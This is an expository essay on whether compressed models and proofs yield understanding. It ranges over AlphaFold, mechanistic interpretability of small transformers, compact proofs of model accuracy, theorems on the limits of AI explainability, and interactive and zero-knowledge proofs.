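
AlphaFold looks like a poor hypothesis under the two-part rule. Writing it down takes about three billion bits, at 32 bits per parameter. Listing the backbone positions in its training structures would take about half as many, assuming 300 amino acids per structure and 30 bits per position. The rule would therefore favor the list, although the list can't predict any new structures.

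The count understates how much the network compresses, because many parameters need far less precision and the network also learned from the sequences. It is about 650 times shorter than the list of 215 million published predictions. But this shows only that it compresses, as a zip file does. Nobody can unpack 93 million numbers in their head, so on Wilkenfeld's account, running AlphaFold doesn't improve a biologist's understanding of folding.

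| | Where will Mars be on a given night? | What shape does this protein have? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | One date | About 1,300 bits for a chain of 300 amino acids |
| Cost of finding the answer | A short calculation | Training the network, then usually minutes to hours per protein |
| Cost of checking it | One look through a telescope | Often months of laboratory work |
| Shortest explanation known | Newton's laws and 63 numbers | Partial rules, and a network of 93 million parameters |
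| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Does not arise | Only apparent |

### Is there a short theory to find?

In one sense a short theory already exists. Chemists expect the sequence to determine the shape for most proteins, and the laws of quantum mechanics fit on a page. A program that applied those laws to the chain and the surrounding water would be short, so the shapes have a low K, like the chess tables. But no computer could run that program for a whole protein. Simulations with simplified forces work for some small proteins. In 2011 a group at D. E. Shaw Research used a special-purpose supercomputer to simulate twelve proteins, of up to 80 amino acids, until they folded. Someone who thinks that explaining means tracing causes can accept such a simulation as an explanation, though its billions of steps are far too many for a person to follow.

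Biologists lack a theory of protein folding that is both short and fast to apply, and there may not be one. IAI's *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* presents folding as a problem that resists the search for a few simple principles. One reason is that a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one. Thousands of small attractions and repulsions nearly cancel, so a rule that leaves some of them out can easily give the wrong shape. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton also proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain lies on a cubic grid. A fast method for every chain in that model would therefore also solve many other problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution. But evolution kept sequences that fold quickly and reliably, so the hard cases may be rare in nature.

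Alternatively, a short theory may exist that nobody has found. Parts of one are already known, such as the tendency of amino acids that repel water to end up inside the protein. OpenFold's success with 10,000 structures also suggests that the regularities are limited in variety. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract. Researchers have extracted them from some small networks. For proteins, Elana Simon and James Zou published the best-known attempt in 2025. They examined ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids, and found about 2,500 features in a single layer that matched concepts such as binding sites and common structural motifs. Some features matched nothing in the databases, and others helped fill gaps in them. The network therefore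 represents much of what biologists know, but these features do not amount to a theory of folding.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this kind of extraction would lead to a new theory. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Michael Nielsen*, Patel imagines training a network on planetary positions in 1500. Someone who looked inside it might find Ptolemy's epicycles, which are circles upon circles, and then a few more. Copernicus's system was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's and, according to Patel, had more epicycles, so a search for shorter descriptions might have rejected it. Nielsen answers that a complicated model can be a first stage, which researchers could then force into simpler and simpler forms. Nobody has shown that this works for anything as large as AlphaFold.

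Nielsen is most interested in a different possibility, that such models are a new kind of object that we should take seriously as explanations. He compares them with equations a hundred pages long. A physicist in 1920 would have given up on such an equation, but today software can manipulate it and sometimes produce a simple answer. An article in The Transmitter takes the opposite view, that AlphaFold replaces the step at which understanding would have happened.

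A model could partly serve as an explanation if people could rely on it to predict what would happen if something were different. Newton's laws, for example, can be used to predict what would happen if a planet had twice the mass. But when Masters and colleagues tested programs on proteins with altered binding pockets, the programs often gave the answer for the unaltered protein.

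## Neural networks small enough to explain completely

Nobody can explain in a few sentences how AlphaFold's 93 million parameters turn a protein's sequence into its shape, but researchers have reduced a few much smaller networks to short procedures. In their field, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from a network's weights how it gets its answers. The small networks do tasks that don't require a neural network, such as adding two numbers, so the researchers can test every input and know the right answer for each.

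### A network that adds by turning

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published the best-known example, a network that adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with more than 200,000 parameters. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of those correctly but almost none of the others, as a lookup table would. After thousands more passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

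The trained network works with circles. A circle is like a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks and a hand that starts at mark 0. In this example, the hand turns 14 marks for each unit of the input number. For 70 that is 980 marks, or eight full turns and 76 marks, and for 60 it is 840, or seven full turns and 49 marks. Turning the hand by both amounts leaves it at 76 + 49 = 125, which is mark 12. The correct answer, 130 − 113 = 17, also takes the hand to mark 12, because 17 × 14 = 238, or two full turns and 12 marks.

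The network represents a position on the dial by the cosine and sine of its angle. If A and B are the angles for 70 and 60, then

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.47)(−0.91) − (−0.88)(0.41) = 0.79,

which is the cosine of the angle at mark 12. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle for that answer. The score is 1 if the two positions coincide and less otherwise.

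A single dial separates the candidates poorly, because 9 and 25 land one mark away from 17 and score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from four more dials, whose hands turn by 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit. If all five dials counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score about 1.4, mainly because 25 lands almost opposite 17 on the dial that turns by 35.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account. About 85 per cent of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer closely followed a simple formula involving just one of the five dials. Removing the five dials from the calculation ruined the network's answers, while removing everything else did no harm. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This sum accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the scores and did slightly better than the network on addition problems outside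 the training set.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that a small change in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method, which they called the Pizza, instead of the Clock described above. In the Pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the tips of the two hands. The direction of this point from the centre depends only on the sum, apart from a possible half-turn. If the hands point in nearly opposite directions, the halfway point is so close to the centre that the network can hardly use it and has to rely on the other dials. Two networks that give the same answers may therefore need different explanations.

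Nanda and colleagues had also not explained how the neurons multiply, when each one only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained this for networks that use the Pizza method. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the quantity the network needs. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. That year Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that several language models with billions of parameters also seem to add by turning dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

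### Turning an explanation into a proof

When researchers test an explanation of a network by removing parts of the network, they learn how well the explanation holds for the inputs they try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test that uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy and measures how long the proof has to be.

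Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers get 99.92 per cent of the sequences right. Their method is easy to state. A component called an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the numbers according to their weight. If the numbers are 12, 40, 41 and 7, then 41 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest.

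Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. A computer then runs the calculation on the weights of one particular network, which gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

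The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and five-number sequences would take about 80 times as many. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that the head's output is an average. It only needs to examine sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the worst about their order. Still shorter proofs examine pairs of numbers, or replace some of the network's tables of weights with simpler ones and allow for the error this introduces.

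| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with two simplified tables | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof is four million times shorter than the first, with a loss of less than five percentage points. The third is only sixteen times shorter than the second, with a further loss of twenty-five points.

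Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting the quantities it leaves unknown. The simplest proof allows the network to be any function, so all 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences are unknown, or about a billion quantities. The second proof leaves about 16,000 unknown. Across 102 proof strategies, those with fewer unknowns tended to be shorter. A short proof isn't necessarily a useful one, since no proof is needed to show that the accuracy is at least zero. But among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the network seemed to give better guarantees, although Gross and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

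They call the obstacle "structureless errors". The head's preference for larger numbers accounts for nearly all of its behaviour, but the weights also contain small irregularities in which nobody has found a pattern. Suppose 64 such errors, each of size 0.1, affect a score. If their signs vary like coin tosses, they usually add up to about 0.8. A proof has to allow for 6.4 unless it examines each error, and examining each one makes the proof long. The problem grows when a network multiplies several tables of weights, because the proof must then assume that the errors in one table combine with those in the next in the worst possible way. One of the short proofs, which uses a crude limit on the errors, guarantees that a network answers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences correctly, although the network gets nearly all of them right.

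As far as anyone can tell, the irregularities are incompressible. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has been looking for ways to estimate a network's behaviour by treating such errors as independent unless there is a reason not to. These estimates are not proofs, and neither is the estimate that the Antihydra machine will never halt, which makes the same kind of assumption.

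In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Two other teams had explained such networks in different ways, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Proofs based on their own explanation took about a third of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. This is a success for the method, but for more than half of the networks even the best explanation gave a weaker guarantee.

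*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the same test for any account of a network's mechanism. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. The explanation is better if the guarantee is higher and the program uses less computation. The test requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but which nobody has for a chatbot's advice.

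| | Why does the network answer 17 to 70 + 60? | How accurate is a max-of-four network? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | Two numbers and more than 200,000 weights | About 8,300 weights |
| Cost of finding the answer | Training the network and working out its method by hand | 140 trillion operations |
| Cost of checking it | Comparing the formula with the network on 12,769 sums | 34 million operations for a guarantee of 95.3% |
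| Shortest explanation known | Five dials | "Favour the largest number and copy it", and a long calculation for the small errors |
| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Does not arise | Only apparent |

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

These networks are tiny, and some authors have tried to prove that larger ones have no complete explanation that people could follow. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a function g that imitates it. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Rao's central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger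 than K(g).

The proof is correct, but the theorem is about K(f), not the number of parameters. Once the addition network gets every sum right, the instruction "add and take the remainder after division by 113" reproduces its answers perfectly, so the theorem allows a one-line explanation. That line doesn't explain how the network's parameters produce those answers.

K(f) can be small even for a very large network. A program that contains the training data and the training procedure, including the seed for its random choices, can in principle reproduce the weights exactly. For AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games, this program would need little more than the rules of chess and the training code. Running it would take an enormous amount of computing and would not explain why a move is good. Rao's definitions, like K, ignore running time.

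The theorem also doesn't specify how large the error must be, and one wrong output is enough to satisfy it. Rao's next theorem gives a minimum for the worst error over all inputs, but that minimum is only the smallest amount by which any single output could change. Suppose a model follows a simple rule on all 100-bit inputs except a million arbitrary ones. Listing the exceptions takes tens of millions of bits, so K(f) is large, yet the simple rule is wrong for fewer than one input in 10²⁴.

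This matters for Rao's policy conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao proves that the error is above zero, then asserts that it is more than negligible for sufficiently complex models. The earlier theorems don't support that step unless "negligible" means no errors at all, and the model with a million exceptions shows that the step can fail if errors are weighted by how often they occur.

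Rao gives one case in which every short explanation is badly wrong. A coin toss decides the yes-or-no answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. Almost certainly, every explanation of up to about 189,000 bits then gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. Rao's theorem extends this to every explanation even slightly shorter than the whole list of answers, which is false. A program that stores 60 per cent of the answers and answers "no" to all other inputs has about 630,000 bits and is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. The proof multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that a given one gets three quarters of the answers right, and this product is tiny only for explanations of up to about 189,000 bits.

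A model trained for a purpose is unlikely to resemble a list of coin tosses, so Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. Such a function can be explained by dividing the space of inputs into cells and giving one value for each. If the output changes no faster than the input and the tolerable error is 0.05, a function of one variable that runs from 0 to 1 needs ten cells, and a function of ten such variables needs about 10¹⁵. These counts apply only to this simple kind of explanation. A function that always gives the same output is perfectly smooth and needs a single value, so Rao is wrong to claim that every smooth function of many variables needs a long explanation. Rao also shows that if the inputs that occur in practice vary in only a few independent ways, the number of cells depends on the number of those ways instead of the number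 of variables.

People often want to know only why a model gave one output. Rao argues that such local explanations can be much shorter, because they only need to hold near one input. The proof is sound if the region is so small that the output barely changes within it. But the explanation is then a single number, such as "about 0.7", which explains the output no better than the program "print 7" explained a digit of pi. For larger regions, Rao again divides the region into cells but doesn't count the bits needed to store their values. So it remains an open question how long a useful explanation of one output has to be.

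### Explanations no longer than the answers

A model's weights are in one sense a complete explanation of it, because anyone who has them can reproduce everything the model does. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, point out that a person reading day and night would need about four years to get through a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They ask whether a much shorter explanation could be just as complete.

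Their theorem covers models that give each possible answer y to a question x a probability, Q(y|x), as language models do. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate all these probabilities from it to any precision. If C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, then, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant,

length of the explanation + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x),

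with all lengths in bits. The logarithm is small if the model considers the answer likely. A model that reliably predicts complicated answers must therefore have a long explanation.

The proof builds a program for y from the explanation. It places all possible answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability. About ten binary digits are enough to identify an answer with probability 1/1024, plus a few to avoid the edges of its segment. The explanation determines the widths, so the explanation, these digits and some fixed decoding instructions form a program that prints y. That program can't be shorter than C(y|x). This step is sound and works for any type of explanation, including accounts of the model's internal workings if its internal values count as part of the answer.

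The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y, because a program can contain y. If a model's answers are 2,000 characters long, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than that. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the explanation of its behaviour on any one question, but this minimum is still never much greater than the length of the longest answer. So if a model's answers are short enough for people to read, the theorem can't rule out an explanation of the model that is also short enough to read.

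The theorem requires no explanation for some complicated answers. A model that predicts a thousand fair coin tosses gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the logarithm of that probability already accounts for the sequence's thousand bits. The theorem does require an explanation when an answer is arbitrary but the model reliably produces it, as with a memorized telephone number. A ten-digit number contains about 33 bits, and a completely faithful explanation of the model's answer has to contain them.

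By Rao's theorem, a perfect imitation of a model that has memorised a million unrelated telephone numbers needs about 33 million bits. Large language models memorise a great many facts, which is a better reason than the inequality to expect that they have no complete short explanation. But someone who asks how the model knows the telephone numbers will probably accept that it has memorised a directory. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and they leave partly faithful explanations and limits on running time to later work.

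Cheng makes a stronger claim, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that if such rules could describe a language model completely, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers wrote in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into rules. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. But the weakness of expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote by hand were inadequate. Rules that researchers extract from a trained network could be far more numerous, or use concepts that no specialist would have mentioned. Nanda's network learned to add by turning five dials without being told to. The dials are readable rules, and they did slightly better than the network itself on new sums.

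## Interactive proofs that convince without explaining

Someone who runs a proof checker can be sure of a theorem without understanding it, but a patient reader can still search the written proof for reasons. In the 1980s computer scientists found ways to convince a person of a claim without providing such a proof. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, replaced the written proof with a conversation between a prover and a verifier, who may be people or programs. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can make random choices, but its work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. The conversation is an interactive proof if an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier of a true claim, and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

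### Two graphs and a coin

A graph is a set of dots, some of which have lines between them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots turns one into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, and every dot touches two lines, but the graphs are not isomorphic because only the ring is in one piece. When larger graphs are not isomorphic, the difference may be harder to point out. Trying every relabelling settles the question, but 100 dots have about 10¹⁵⁸ relabellings.

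Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, describe how a prover can convince a verifier that two graphs differ.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, relabels its dots at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

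If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell which one was relabelled, by trying every relabelling if necessary. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

The verifier tossed the coins, so it knew all 20 answers in advance. It learned only that the prover knew them too, which is strong evidence that the graphs differ but gives no hint of how they differ. A record of the conversation would not convince anyone else, since the verifier could have written it alone, even if the graphs were isomorphic.

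The small chance of error is essential. Goldreich and colleagues note that interactive proofs that never accept a false claim can prove only what short written certificates can. Nobody knows whether every pair of different graphs has a short certificate showing that they differ, although many complexity theorists expect so.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that conversations can prove much more than written certificates can, contrary to what researchers first thought. Its method led to what is now the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check an enormous sum while calculating only one value of the function being summed.

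One use is counting the solutions of a logical formula. The formula "x or y" is true in three of the four possible cases. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not x" with 1 − x and "x and y" with xy, the formula becomes

F(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy.

F is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its values at the four true/false assignments add up to 3. The prover and verifier agree to keep only remainders after division by 7, which leaves the numbers 0 to 6. F also has values at inputs such as 5, which don't stand for true or false, and the protocol depends on those values.

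Suppose first that the prover honestly claims a total of 3.

1. The prover adds up F over y only and sends the result, g(x) = F(x, 0) + F(x, 1) = x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number, such as 5. Since g(5) = 6, the claim is now that F(5, 0) + F(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends h(y) = F(5, y) = 5 − 4y, which is the same as 5 + 3y because −4 and 3 differ by 7. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 8 = 13, which leaves 6.
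4. The verifier picks another random number, such as 3, and calculates F(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which leaves 0. This agrees with h(3) = 14, which also leaves 0, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 4. Sending x + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover sends a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. When the verifier picks 5, this line gives 11, which is 4 modulo 7, while the true value is 6. The prover must now defend the false value 4 and sends 5 + y, which passes the next check because 5 + 6 = 11 is also 4 modulo 7. But when the verifier picks 3, that line gives 8, which is 1 modulo 7, while F(5, 3) is 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

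The lie succeeds only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which the false line meets the true one. Two different lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most one in seven in each round, and 13/49, or about 27 per cent, over both. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the general limit on this chance as md/p, where m is the number of variables, d the highest power of any variable and p the number of remainders. Replacing 7 with a 39-digit prime makes the chance negligible.

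The protocol saves almost no work when there are only four values. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ values, but the verifier still needs only 100 short rounds and one value of F.

The claim that the numbers up to 7,825 have no good colouring is equivalent to the claim that a formula with 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses has no solutions. An interactive proof can check this as a claim that a sum over all assignments to the variables is zero. By a rough calculation, the messages between prover and verifier would fit into 25 megabytes, while the solver's proof takes up 200 terabytes. But an honest prover who followed the protocol directly would have to add up 2³⁷⁴⁵ terms, which no computer can do.

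In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to narrow this gap for computations that split into many parallel parts. Their prover does only moderately more work than the original computation. This makes it practical to ask a remote computer for both a result and a quickly checked proof that it is correct.

### How far interaction reaches

Boston University's *IP = PSPACE* dates Lund and colleagues' result to 13 December 1989 and Adi Shamir's extension of it to 26 December. Shamir showed that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle using memory that grows as a power of the question's length, however long it takes.

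A typical question in this class is whether, for every x, there is a y such that for every z some formula holds. Shamir's method replaces "there is" with a sum and "for every" with a product, and the statement is true if the result is not zero. Each product can double the highest power in the polynomial, so after 50 of them the prover might have to send about 10¹⁵ coefficients. But 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the method can replace x², x³ and higher powers with x without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, the only ones that matter to the logic. The replacement changes the values at other numbers, such as 5, so the prover has to justify it in an extra round of the same kind.

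Every question with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can, given enough time, go through every possible conversation and work out the best prover's chance of success. IP, the class of questions with interactive proofs, is therefore exactly PSPACE.

Such questions are like asking whether White has a move in chess such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on until White wins. If the number of moves is limited, a prover could convince a verifier that the answer is yes. The prover's first message would show which first moves win, as an endgame table does, but not why they win.

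Every formula without solutions has a short interactive proof that it has none, although some of these formulas have only extremely long written proofs if NP ≠ coNP. So the length of the shortest written proof does not limit how quickly a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a verifier.

### Reading sixty bits of a proof

A written proof can also be quick to check if its format is right. Suppose someone falsely claims that the numbers up to 7,825 have a good colouring, and offers a good colouring of the first 7,824 with 7,825 added in red. Only seven triples contain 7,825, so at most seven of the 9,472 triples are all one colour. A checker looking at one random triple would usually find nothing wrong.

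The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and others proved in 1992, removes this difficulty. A program can translate the puzzle into a larger one with the property that, if the original has no solution, every attempt at the larger one breaks at least a fixed share of the rules. Likewise, a program can rewrite any proof in a formal system so that a checker who reads a constant number of randomly chosen bits will always accept a correct proof, and will reject any supposed proof of a false statement with at least some fixed probability. Harsha (2004), in *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs*, notes that three bits are enough. If a three-bit check misses a false statement about half the time, twenty repetitions read 60 bits and miss it about once in a million times, whether the proof fills a page or 200 terabytes.

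A single error in a long proof can show up in a few bits if the proof is written in a code that spreads every part of it over the whole text. For example, the lines x + 1 and 2x + 1 from the sum-check example have the same value at 0, but if we list their values at all seven numbers, the two lists differ in the other six places. PCPs use codes of this sort, together with tests that check whether a few entries of the list are consistent with each other.

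According to *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024), the first version of the theorem lengthened proofs by up to a power of their length, and each test had only a tiny chance of catching a false statement. Later work by Eli Ben-Sasson, Madhu Sudan and Irit Dinur reduced the growth to a factor that depends on the logarithm of the length. For the 200-terabyte proof that logarithm is about 50, and a factor of even 50 would produce a 10-petabyte proof. Kopparty, Meir and Stichtenoth showed that the rewritten proof can be only a constant number of times longer than the original if the checker reads many more bits.

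The rewritten proof is no easier to understand than the original. A reader of the original can at least look at one step and see what it means, but a single bit of the rewritten proof may depend on thousands of steps, and the 60 bits that satisfy the checker contain no recognisable part of the argument. The program that rewrites the proof adds no ideas, so the best way to find out why the theorem holds is to decode the proof and read the original.

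### Learning nothing but the truth of the claim

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked how much a verifier learns from a proof. Showing a three-colouring of a map proves that one exists, but also reveals the colouring itself. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The formal definition requires a simulator, a program that produces, without the prover's help, conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Because the verifier could run the simulator itself, it could already calculate anything it can calculate from a conversation with the prover.

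An example is a proof that two graphs are isomorphic, by a prover who knows the relabelling and wants to keep it secret.

1. The prover relabels one of the graphs at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two original graphs.
3. The prover shows how to relabel that graph to get H.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match only one of them, and the prover fails half the time. Twenty repetitions again reduce the prover's chance of passing every round to below one in a million.

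The simulator guesses which graph the verifier will choose and makes H from that one. If the guess is right, the simulator can answer; otherwise it deletes the attempt and restarts the round. H looks the same whichever graph it came from, so half the guesses are right even if the verifier breaks the rules, and a round takes two attempts on average. The simulated conversations have exactly the same probabilities as real ones.

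The earlier protocol, for graphs that differ, probably fails this test. A dishonest verifier could send a third graph in place of a relabelled copy and learn which of the two original graphs it matches. Goldreich and colleagues give a modified version that prevents this.

They also proved that every claim with a short certificate has a zero-knowledge proof, if secure encryption is possible. For example, a prover can show that a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours and puts each country's colour in a locked box, and the verifier opens the boxes of two neighbours picked at random. If the colouring is good, the verifier only ever sees two different random colours. If no good colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must fail the check. On a map with 1,000 pairs of neighbours, a cheating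 prover has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 14,000 rounds. Other short certificates can be translated into colourings, so a mathematician with a formal proof of a theorem could convince colleagues that it exists without revealing any of its steps.

Later work extended the result to every claim that has an interactive proof, and so to all of PSPACE. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) combines the idea with the PCP theorem to rewrite proofs so that they are zero-knowledge, only slightly longer than the originals, and checkable by reading a constant number of places.

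The cryptocurrency Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs in its private payments. The payer proves that the money exists and has not already been spent, without disclosing who is paying whom or how much.

It is therefore a theorem that zero-knowledge proofs convince without adding understanding, if understanding a proof means being able to do something new with it. A person who understands why two graphs are isomorphic can produce the relabelling, but the conversation above leaves the verifier no better able to do so. The theorem covers only what the verifier can calculate in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, the verifier could find the relabelling without help.

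### Does the verifier know the theorem?

Mathematicians already had a simpler kind of probabilistic proof. In 1980 Michael Rabin published a quick test that uses a randomly chosen number below a large number n to check whether n is prime. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will show this. A number that passes ten such tests is almost certainly prime, because a non-prime has at most about a one in a million chance of passing them all. Yet mathematicians do not accept such a result as a theorem.

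The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs. They accept proofs that leave out steps, run to hundreds of pages or depend on computers, and the risk of error in these may be far greater than one in a million. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), Fallis looked for an epistemic aim that only deductive proofs serve. In *Response to “What Is the Goal of Proof?”* (2002), he concluded that there may be no such aim that satisfactorily explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs.

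*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) describes ordinary proofs as transferable, meaning that an expert who reads one can become convinced without relying on the author's word. A published list of ten numbers for which n passed a randomized primality test is not transferable, because a dishonest author could have tried thousands and kept ten that failed to show n was composite. Readers can run the test with numbers they choose themselves, but then they are convinced by their own test rather than the author's.

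Easwaran's distinction between transferable and non-transferable proofs fits interactive proofs well. The record of a zero-knowledge conversation gives other people no evidence, because a simulator could have produced it. But the distinction doesn't separate deductive proofs from all probabilistic ones. Anyone can publish a probabilistically checkable proof, and each reader can check it with their own coin tosses, without trusting the author. Fallis has replied that transferability is a real advantage but doesn't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs altogether.

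Another objection compares probabilistic proofs to lotteries. If you hold one ticket in a million, you will almost certainly lose, but most philosophers deny that you know this before the draw. In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami argues that anyone who counts a probabilistic proof as knowledge must also accept that people can know such things about lotteries. This is a good reason not to say that we know a result proved this way, but a weaker reason not to believe it. We can make the risk that a protocol accepts a false claim by chance as small as we like, while nobody can calculate the risk of a mistake in a 500-page argument.

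The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a false claim passes, which is different from the chance that a claim is false given that it has passed. If cheating provers tried the graph protocol on ten million pairs of isomorphic graphs, about ten pairs would pass. The verifier's confidence should therefore depend on how plausible the claim was beforehand, unless there are enough rounds to make this unimportant. A hundred rounds reduce the chance that a false claim passes to less than one in 10³⁰.

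| | Do these two graphs differ? | Does this formula have no solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | Two lists of lines | The formula |
| Cost of finding the answer | No polynomial-time method known | No polynomial-time method known |
| Cost of checking it | Twenty rounds with a powerful prover | One round per variable with a powerful prover |
| Shortest explanation known | Often an obvious difference; in the worst case, a long search | In the worst case, a long search |
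| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Only apparent | Conjectured for the worst cases, since it follows from NP ≠ coNP |

### What the verifier has to trust

Goldwasser and colleagues write that the verifier needs to trust only "the randomness of its own coin tosses". The prover's honesty, methods and motives don't matter, which is why proposals for debate between AI systems borrow from this theory. If the prover could predict the coins, both the graph protocol and sum-check would fail. In sum-check, the prover may see each random number only after sending its polynomial for that round.

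The verifier also relies on the theorem that the protocol works. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, used the proof checker Isabelle to verify that theorem for sum-check, partly because experts had made mistakes about similar systems. One published analysis understated the chance of cheating. In another system, which Zcash used, the public data needed for checking contained extra information that made the system insecure.

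Practical systems add further assumptions. Many are what cryptographers call arguments, in which cheating is possible but would take an infeasible amount of computing. Many also remove the conversation, so that anyone can check the result later. The prover calculates the verifier's "random" numbers by applying a scrambling function to its own messages. The resulting proof is convincing only if the prover can't steer the function's output. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues report that one description of this step left out some of the values that should go into the function, and that several working systems inherited the flaw.

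## The Navier–Stokes and quasi-Riemann proofs of 2026

After an interactive proof, the verifier can be certain that a claim is true without knowing why. Specialists in the mathematics of fluids were in a similar position for some weeks in September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof of a famous statement about the Navier–Stokes equations, along with a version checked in Lean, but hardly anyone could explain how the proof worked. By November, two mathematicians had written a full account for human readers. Specialists took about two weeks to understand a second OpenAI proof, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

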